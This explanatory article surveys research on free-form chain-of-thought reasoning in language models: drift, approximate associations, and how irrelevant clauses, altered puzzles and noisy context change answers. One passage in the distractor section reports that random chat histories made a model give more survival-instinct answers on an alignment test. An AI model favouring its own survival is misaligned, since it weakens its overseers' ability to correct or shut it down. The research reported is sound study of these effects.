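# Unstructured Reasoning in General-Purpose AI Models: Drift, Approximate Association and Spurious Generalisation

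## What is unstructured reasoning, and what does it mean for it to drift?

Unstructured reasoning, or free-form reasoning, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes to reach an answer when the model alone determines the steps, their order and when to stop, and nothing outside it checks them. General-purpose models, which developers train on broad data for many kinds of task, usually reason this way. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such reasoning. Some hold that it drifts toward loose associations, irrelevant details and rules that the evidence does not support. Others point out that models now solve very hard problems this way.

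### How a model comes to write out its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is written p(x_t | x_<t), where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is all the tokens before it. Software draws one token at random from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield different answers on different runs. Each token also becomes input for the next step, so an early mistake stays in the text that later steps build on, although the model can still write a correction after it.

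Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the name "chain of thought" for a series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that lead to the final output. They placed eight worked examples, including the steps, before each new question. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores. The gain vanished in two controls, one in which the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps and one in which it wrote the steps after the answer, so the content of the steps mattered and had to come before the answer. Some earlier methods, listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), had used formal languages for the intermediate steps, so using ordinary prose was a move away from structure.

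A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without needing the examples, because its training rewards chains that reach the correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this procedure for a model called R1-Zero. The model writes 16 attempts at each training question, and a program assigns each attempt a reward by comparing its final answer with the known one. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more probable and the low-scoring ones less probable.

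This reward places no constraint on the reasoning. A chain that goes through three irrelevant topics and reaches the right number gets the same reward as a clean derivation. Even so, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The chains grew longer, and the word "wait" began to appear often as the model went back over earlier steps. The chains also mixed English and Chinese, because the reward did not penalise that either.

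### One problem at five degrees of structure

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that shows what structure can add. A bakery bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves are left? The answer is 74.

The free-text chain of thought that Gao and colleagues reproduce adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The prose is fluent and the arithmetic is correct, but the chain subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them.

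A prescribed sequence of steps comes next. The prompt might require the model to restate the problem, list the known values, choose an approach, solve step by step and verify. Verifying gives the model another chance to notice which way the six loaves moved. But the same model fills in every step, and nothing rejects a bad step.

With an executed program, the model writes code and an interpreter runs it, which is the method that Gao and colleagues proposed:

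```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The Python interpreter always does the arithmetic correctly, even when the code contains the wrong sum. If the code has a minus sign before `returned`, Python gives 62 and raises no error.

A proof assistant goes further. It is a program that accepts a statement only if every step follows by fixed rules, and *VeryTrace* (2026) places such tools (Lean, Isabelle, Coq) at the opposite end of the verification spectrum from chain of thought. In Lean, the bakery calculation takes one line:

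```
example : 200 - 93 - 39 + 6 = 74 := rfl
```

Lean rejects the line if 62 replaces 74, but it accepts `200 - 93 - 39 - 6 = 62` because that equation is true. The proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but someone or something still has to write the premises correctly.

The last case is a system built only for this task, such as a stock ledger with boxes for loaves baked, sold and returned. It always computes baked − sold + returned, so it cannot subtract a return. It also cannot answer any other question, and a person has to enter the 6 in the right box.

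A program or a proof can therefore still contain the misreading of "returned", and the ledger is free of it only because somebody else interprets the word. Real systems also combine different degrees of structure. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026), for example, interleaves ordinary prose with formal checks on its steps.

### Reasoning structure and output format

A model can produce structured output without structured reasoning. JSON, for example, is a notation that stores data as labelled fields, and many applications require it so that other software can read a model's output. But `{"answer": 62}` is valid JSON whether or not 62 is the correct number of loaves.

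*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) distinguishes an answer's presentation from its content. A format specifies only the presentation, so it should not change accuracy. The "format tax" is the accuracy of free-form answers minus that of formatted ones. Developers can impose a format by asking for it in the prompt or by enforcing a grammar, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. Across six open-weight models, Lee and colleagues compared free-form and formatted answers in 144 combinations of model, task, format and enforcement method. Formatting significantly lowered accuracy in 72 and raised it in 4. Three newer closed models showed little or no loss when the prompt merely asked for the format.

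In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) separates the two things directly by giving models hard competition mathematics under three conditions: a plain request to think step by step, prescribed analytical steps in prose, and the same steps inside a JSON schema.

| Model | Free text | Prescribed steps in prose | Same steps in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
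| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

For the two weaker models, most of the drop in score appears between the second and third columns, where only the format changes. An experimenter who compared only free text with JSON would have attributed the whole drop to the structure. The prescribed steps did not help either, and in those two models they lowered scores by eight or nine points.

The Haiku figure needs careful interpretation because much of the drop came from answers that ran out of their token allowance, and Lee and colleagues found that the same model gained slightly under JSON on an easier set of mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini is a clearer case because its loss persisted with four times the allowance. Fan found that letting the weaker models reason freely before converting the result to JSON recovered roughly 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy.

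The main cause of the performance loss from format requirements is unsettled. Lee and colleagues trace most of it to the prompt's request for a format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it mainly to grammar enforcement, which lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.3 points and Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. The two studies tested mostly different models, and the main cause may well vary by model. Format requirements can also help. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Gemini 1.5 Flash did markedly better on one classification task when answering in JSON, probably because the format limited the possible answers.

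Reasoning written in JSON can be structured when something outside the model uses the fields. The method in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) requires each step to name its premises, logical rule and conclusion in a formal language. A verifier then checks each step, and the chain receives the full reward only if every step passes. The reasoning would be just as structured without the JSON syntax, as long as the verifier still checked each step.

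### Association, generalisation and drift

An *approximate association* is a link between a cue and an answer that often holds in the training data but does not follow from the problem. Suppose Maria gives away 5 pens and has 12 left, and the question is how many she had at first. In school problems the word "left" usually goes with subtraction, so a model that follows the cue answers 7 instead of the correct 17.

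A *spurious generalisation* is a rule that goes beyond the evidence or rests on an irrelevant feature. Suppose a model receives three rejected loan applications, all of which lack a signature and happen to be dated on a Monday. The model concludes that the bank rejects applications dated on a Monday.

*Drift* is movement, during reasoning or acting, away from the features that determine the right answer and toward others. Suppose a lease requires 30 days' notice, and a model is asked whether a tenant who gave notice on 10 March and left on 2 April gave enough. In its chain of thought, the model correctly counts 23 days. It then turns to a broken boiler mentioned in her letter, then to the landlord's duty to make repairs, and concludes that the notice was sufficient. This is drift because the model had the deciding fact and moved away from it. An association between broken boilers and wronged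 tenants may have caused the move, so the categories overlap.

Researchers also use "drift" in several other ways. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) use "reasoning drift" to describe a model backtracking from an accurate line of reasoning because it misinterprets diverse information. They estimate that this affects about 34% of the claims in a fact-checking dataset. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines drift as the distance in meaning between one output and the next, whether or not either is right, so a model that corrects itself has drifted by this definition. *When Thinking Drifts* (2025) applies the term to chains of reasoning about a video that seem logical but rely on things the video does not show.

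The most precise version comes from Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*. They interrupt a chain at step t and force an answer. The probability that this answer is correct is the *commitment*, π_t. The probability that the chain will end correctly if it runs on is the *verdict*, Φ_t. Each change in the commitment then splits in two:

π_(t+1) − π_t = b_t + η_t

The drift b_t is the expected change given the text so far, and η_t is the unpredictable part of the change, which averages zero. The gap π_t − Φ_t equals minus the total drift still expected. In the lease example, suppose an answer forced just after the count of 23 days would be right 95% of the time, but only 70% of completed chains end with the right answer. The remaining drift is then −25 points, and stopping there would raise accuracy by 25 points. Drift is positive when further reasoning helps.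 It measures only changes in correctness, so a chain that digresses to the boiler and returns to the right answer may show no net drift.

### Telling drift from other errors

According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a response is a reasoning failure if it departs significantly from logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. This criterion covers both a wrong date and a wandering argument, which need different remedies.

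The bakery answer of 62 was a random slip if the model gives 74 on most other runs, and a consistent mistake if it gives 62 every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by asking the same question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most tests. It splits the error into squared bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It equals 0 when the model makes the same error every time and 1 when the errors have no consistent direction.

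Drift can appear on either side of that split. If the reasoning drifts to the boiler in every run, the tenant gets the same wrong answer 30 times. If it drifts to the boiler in one run and to the deposit in another, but stays on the dates in a third, the answers vary. Repeated sampling therefore shows whether an error is stable, but someone still has to read the reasoning to see where it went.

Drift is also different from a missing fact, though the two can be hard to tell apart. Chungkham and colleagues illustrate drift with the claim that remittances to Kenya exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One piece of evidence gives that figure and another gives 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same sum. The model labelled the evidence as conflicting. Perhaps its reasoning drifted, as they argue, but a model that lacked the exchange rate would have made the same error, and supplying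 the rate would fix it.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim examined here is that free-form reasoning degrades unless something outside the model structures it. The weak form is only that such reasoning degrades under identifiable conditions.

The strong form is based on a simple calculation. *When Thinking Drifts* sets out that if each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, a chain of T steps is free of error with probability (1 − ε)^T. At a 1% error rate, a chain of 100 steps is free of error only about 37% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are never corrected, but reasoning models often go back and fix their steps, so a chain can contain an error and still end correctly.

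Existing results already count against the strong form. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, held a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the correct answer. Fan reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on AIME problems in free text. Both results come from mathematics problems with answers a program can check, which is the kind of work that reasoning models train on, so they are much weaker evidence about work on documents such as leases.

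The problem with the weak form is that everything fails under some condition, so it is worth asserting only if it specifies the conditions and there is evidence of the effect in more than one model. One candidate condition is a long chain of reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) reports that when models fill in missing parts of proofs about computer programs, their chains often start with a reasonable strategy but gradually deviate from it as they lengthen.

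A model's competence at one task is a poor guide to its competence at another, which is a problem for people who act on its conclusions. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, relays the finding that general-purpose models can excel in complex contexts and still fail at counting objects. Reading the chain of thought helps somewhat. When Wei and colleagues inspected 50 chains that had reached the right answer, 48 were sound and 2 had reached it by coincidence. But the chain about the video seems plausible to anyone who has not watched the video. A second run may expose a slip, and a reference work supplies a missing fact, but to catch drift, the reader of the lease answer has to go back to the two dates and count.

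## Do irrelevant details and familiar wording change a model's answer?

Irrelevant details do change models' answers, though not always in the way the best-known studies claimed. A detail can draw a model toward a particular wrong answer, such as when the word "left" suggests subtraction in the problem about Maria's pens. It can also change some answers for no reason a reader could find in the text. Only the first effect supports the claim that models follow approximate associations. Average accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two effects, and it may not change at all when the second occurs.

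### GSM-Symbolic and the clause that changes nothing

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers and conditions that keep the answer sensible. A template for the bakery problem would let the number of loaves baked vary but require it to exceed the number sold. Software filled each template 50 times, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions. Every version of a question needs the same reasoning, and the new numbers stay close to the original range, so harder arithmetic should not explain a lower score. The study tested 25 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview.

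Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. The spread alone is weak evidence of fragile reasoning, because chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model gets 85% of such questions right, each independently of the others, its score on sets of 100 has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically lie about 16 points apart.

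Stronger evidence of a problem is that most models did better on the original wording. For 21 of the 25, the score on the original 100 questions was above the middle of the distribution of scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation, meaning that some of the test questions were in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and accuracy also fell as questions gained clauses. But for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, the drop from the original questions to the new versions was negligible.

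The paper's best-known result comes from GSM-NoOp, a variant that adds one clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer. In the bakery problem, the clause might be that five of the loaves sold in the morning were smaller than usual. A model that subtracts those five has used the number only because it appears in the problem. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and giving the models worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses did not fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models mostly match patterns and do not reason formally.

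The main objection is that the clauses may not be irrelevant. People who set a problem rarely mention that some of the loaves were small unless it matters, so a solver who adjusts for it may be reasonably guessing what the question means. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with new questions because Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117. One rejected clause stated that three of a basketball player's baskets had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change his total.

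GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 then answered both sets. The results on the unaudited clauses almost exactly reproduced the large drop of 2024, when GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the 117 audited clauses, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The post's results suggest that the drop disappeared because the questions changed, since the version of GPT-4o that was current in 2024 also shows no significant drop on the audited clauses. The rerun therefore provides little evidence about whether models have improved since 2024, although the post presents it as evidence that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models.

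The audit used a model to screen out ambiguous clauses, and it may have screened out exactly the ones that mislead models. It rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which most people would ignore, but kept a remark that a worker had taken unpaid leave in an earlier month. When Claude Opus did the auditing, it kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, though the drops were insignificant on that set too. With only 117 questions, the standard error for a model that gets about 95% of them right is about 2 points, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. GSM-NoOp is still poor evidence that models cannot tell what matters, but truly irrelevant clauses may have a small effect.

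### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A famous puzzle ought to mislead a model more than an irrelevant clause does, because the puzzle's solution probably appears many times in the training data. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants by hand, each with a small change that alters the answer. They tested six closed models, dated from October 2024 to May 2025, and five open ones.

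In a classic puzzle, an ant stands at each corner of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge, and the question is how likely a collision is. Only two of the eight possible combinations of directions avoid a collision (all clockwise or all counter-clockwise), so the answer is 3/4. In a variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and never meet, and the answer is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4 to the variant. One response explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which turned the variant back into the classic puzzle.

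The strongest models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, o3 did best, solving 89 of 149 (59.7%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (58.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 (54.4%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.3%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.3%) and GPT-4o (29.5%). The open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral to 49.7% for Qwen. With only 149 puzzles, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

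Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe recall of the original puzzle's solution as one of the two dominant kinds of error, along with over-elaborate answers. They do not count the wrong answers that match that solution, so o3's 60 errors are only an upper limit on how often it gave the remembered solution instead of the right one.

Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. In one puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. In the well-known version, the lions have not eaten for three years, so they are dead. The answer key for the variant is the room of fires, apparently because the fires are in fireplaces, although the puzzle describes the room as full of them. The ant puzzle is open to a similar objection, because a person might also read "randomly pick the clockwise direction"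 as a mistake.

The models' answers about the lions are nevertheless the clearest evidence of recall in the study. All three models chose the lions, the familiar answer, and justified it by falsely claiming that three days without food would leave a lion dead or harmless. A charitable reading of the question cannot explain that claim.

Models that reason before answering did better. Of the 149 variants, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 did not. But these are different models, so the gap cannot be credited to reasoning alone. The five open models' scores rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points when they were prompted to follow set steps, check their answer at the end, and avoid memorised solutions and unstated assumptions. Some of the errors were evidently avoidable, though four of the five models still failed on most of the variants.

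### Distractors in documents and chat histories

Outside tests, irrelevant material is more likely to arrive in a retrieved document or an earlier conversation. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built a benchmark called NoisyBench to measure its effect. It combines eleven existing tests of four kinds: answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, using tools, and alignment, which here covers social bias and signs of self-awareness or a survival instinct. Each of the 2,766 questions appears alone, with random documents, with a random chat history, and with a "hard negative", a passage that resembles the question but does not help to answer it. The retrieval tests already included hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for the reasoning and alignment tests, and a filter removed any that changed the answer or gave it away.

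| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

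Every model lost accuracy in every noisy condition, and hard negatives caused the largest losses. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 80%, comes from the small model in the last row, and the averaging method inflates it. The averages in the table are harmonic means, which lie close to the lowest of the scores they combine. That model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which pulled its average down. With an ordinary average, the losses would still be large, at about 45% instead of 81% for that model and about 29% instead of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

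The damage varies widely across tasks. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on the 2025 AIME. A competition problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas in a retrieval task the model has to work out which passages to trust, so a passage that looks right is a more serious obstacle.

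Lee, Jo and colleagues also claim that random distractors are enough to produce misaligned answers. Their example is Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 94.0% to 60.5% on the social-bias test. However, their results show that this drop occurred with hard negatives. The score was 90.0% with random documents and 84.0% with random chat. The survival-instinct test supports the claim better, since the same model's score fell from 84.4% to 53.7% with a random chat history.

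Lee, Jo and colleagues sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity of meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. The researchers describe this as inverse scaling, in which more computation goes with worse answers. Longer distractors did not lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning was probably a response to the distractor's content. But the researchers did not control the length of the reasoning. A confusing passage could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, in which case cutting the reasoning short would not help. Settling this requires varying the reasoning length directly, as earlier work with counting questions and distractors had done.

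Training can reduce the problem. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised Qwen3-4B's average score under hard negatives from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful passage while reasoning raised it to 33.4.

### Text with no meaning at all

All the distractors so far contain real words, whose meanings could affect a model's answer. To avoid this as far as possible, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, made pseudo-words from random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "qzdk", and placed 10,000 tokens of them before each question. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice academic questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). Eight models answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times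 with it, twice for each of ten texts. In the main experiment, reasoning was off or at its lowest setting.

GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, which looks like robustness. But an average also stays still when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues measure the change on each question. Let s_i0 be the probability that the model answers question i correctly without added text, and s_ij the probability when text j comes first. With M texts, the change on question i is

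Δ_i = (s_i1 + … + s_iM) / M − s_i0

The mean change is the average of Δ_i over all N questions. *Instability* averages the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction:

INS = (|Δ_1| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss among the worst-affected questions, here the worst 10%.

Suppose a test has ten questions. The added text raises the model's chance of answering one question correctly from 0.3 to 0.7, lowers it on another from 0.9 to 0.5, and leaves the other eight unchanged. The mean change is (0.4 − 0.4)/10 = 0, so comparing only the two accuracy scores would suggest that the text had no effect. Instability is (0.4 + 0.4)/10 = 0.08. The worst 10% is a single question, so worst-tail degradation is 0.4.

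Both measures come out above zero even when the text has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, it might succeed 12 times in one batch of 20 and 9 times in the other, and this difference of 0.15 would count as instability. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate how much change chance alone would produce. They draw an imitation baseline and ten imitation "with text" groups from the no-text answers only, and compute both measures on them. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average results from the observed values. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 4.6% and the noise 2.2%, which leaves 2.4%. Its worst-tail degradation was 20.6% before the correction and 10.0% after it. About half of the apparent effect was noise, so results of this kind are hard to interpret without such a correction.

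The corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points, are:

| Model | Accuracy without text | Mean change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
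| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average score did not change, but the model lost about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. The text can also raise scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on average on GPQA-Diamond when given 10,000 tokens of nonsense.

In one of the GPT-5.4 examples, added text changed the model's answer to 22 / 2 + 9. Without the text, the model first gave 19, worked out 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option. With the text, it again began with 19, but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. In both cases the model answered before doing any working, and the added text determined whether its explanation corrected the mistake.

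Even 10 tokens of pseudo-words had a measurable effect. With longer additions, GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also influenced which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. More natural material had similar effects, and earlier questions and answers on unrelated topics caused more instability than the pseudo-words did.

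Reasoning helped a good deal. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort, which averaged about 130 reasoning tokens, sharply reduced both measures. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce worst-tail degradation for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to think step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. At high effort GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Free-form reasoning removed most of the effect here, which counts against the strong form of the claim. The main results also provide little evidence about drift, since they come from models that hardly reasoned before answering.

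### Attraction to a cue, or only instability?

If a cue attracts models, the wrong answer they give should be the one it suggests, and different models should tend to make the same mistake.

The pseudo-words fail this test because they suggest no answer and the affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' per-question changes was 0.00. Sampling noise does not explain this, because each model's own pattern was fairly stable. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's trials in half, the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. The word "instability" is therefore slightly misleading, since the shift tends to recur for a given model and question. Asking again with the same kind of text in front may well give the same wrong answer.

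The lion and ant puzzles pass the test. Each time, models from three companies gave the same wrong answer, which was the answer to the famous version of the puzzle. These cases are hard to explain as disturbance alone, though they don't show why training produces a pull toward the familiar answer.

NoisyBench falls somewhere in between. Random documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 7 points and hard negatives lowered it by 30, so the difference of 23 points is a very rough estimate of the effect of resemblance to the question. The passages may differ in other ways too, and hard negatives do not always lower scores more. On MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.0% with random documents and 63.3% with hard negatives. Lee, Jo and colleagues also report scores without recording whether the wrong answers came from the distractor, which a test of attraction needs to do.

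Anyone who doubts a particular answer can run a small version of that test. In the lease example, suppose the model concludes that the tenant gave enough notice. The user could delete the paragraph about the boiler and ask several more times to see whether the answer depends on it. They could also replace it with an equally long paragraph about the colour of the front door, to see whether the boiler details affected the answer or whether any extra paragraph would have the same effect.

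## Why do language models fall back on approximate associations?

Researchers have proposed several compatible mechanisms. Training on likely text may favour likely answers. A model may match fragments of solved problems it has seen, or combine several rough estimates internally. Its chain of thought may also copy patterns from the model's training data. Some of the evidence is causal, because researchers changed the training data or the activity inside a model and the answers changed. In other cases, researchers inferred a mechanism from a model's mistakes, which other mechanisms could often produce too. The best-known results date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models no longer show some of these failures.

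### Training on likely text

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token of internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that this affects a model even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Three shifts are common online, namely 13 (which forums use to hide spoilers), 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 1 (the usual textbook example). Anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2.

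GPT-4's accuracy at decoding shift ciphers varied sharply with the size of the shift, even though the prompt gave it the shift and an example. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded about half with a shift of 13 and fewer than 3% with each of the other shifts. Its wrong answers were often fluent. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", enciphered with a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The first four words have the right number of letters, so the model had apparently picked up the outline of the sentence and filled it in with plausible words.

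A sorting test makes it less likely that models do worse on rare tasks simply because those tasks are harder. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which a large sample of web text mentions about 150 times less often. With numbers, where the sample mentions both orders about equally often, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not difficult in itself.

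The likelihood of the answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded text, and the second measures how common the candidate is in text. If the model decoded perfectly, only one candidate would fit, and the second factor would make no difference. Suppose instead that its decoding is imperfect, and the correct name "Annathon" fits only three times as well as "Annabeth", while "Annabeth" is ten times as common. The product of the two factors is then higher for the wrong name, by 10 to 3. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this substitution. The rule describes what a good predictor of text would do, and McCoy and colleagues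 do not claim that a model computes the two factors separately.

These experiments show that the choice of task and the wording of the answer affect accuracy. They do not show directly that frequency in training is the cause, because nobody retrained GPT-4 on different text, and the frequencies come from public collections used in place of its undisclosed training data. Accuracy also does not always follow frequency. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the collection used.

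A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Most of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming a word from the first letters of the words in a list and 3% at forming one from the second letters, whereas o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%. But o1-preview's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between sorting in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order also came back when every word in the list began with the same letter.

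Reasoning training had evidently given the model a procedure that worked on rare tasks but had not removed its preference for likely text. That preference may affect the written steps as well as the answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on all 25 shifts, using words at five levels of likelihood. McCoy and colleagues cite it as evidence that likelihood still affects models that write out their steps.

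Researchers also suspect causes other than next-word prediction. In work surveyed by Song and colleagues, some researchers attribute the problem to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, being spread too thinly on complex tasks. Others trace some biases to the human raters whose preferences shape later training.

### Matching fragments of solved problems

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models solve multi-step problems by recognising pieces of earlier solutions. The paper describes a calculation as a graph in which each intermediate value is linked to the values it depends on. To work out 7 × 49, for example, one multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. A model that has learned this procedure can apply it to longer numbers,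 whereas a model that has only stored fragments does well only when a new problem is made up of familiar ones.

In early 2023, GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025). To test whether the models just lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, which included three digits by three and two by four, but Quanta Magazine reports that it scored 2% on four digits by three. Training GPT-3 to write out every step did not help it with larger problems either.

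The wrong answers were often partly right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors: a number ending in 3 times a number ending in 4 always ends in 2. Dziri and colleagues measure such shortcuts by *relative information gain*, the share of the uncertainty (H) about an output digit Y that disappears once certain input digits X are known:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

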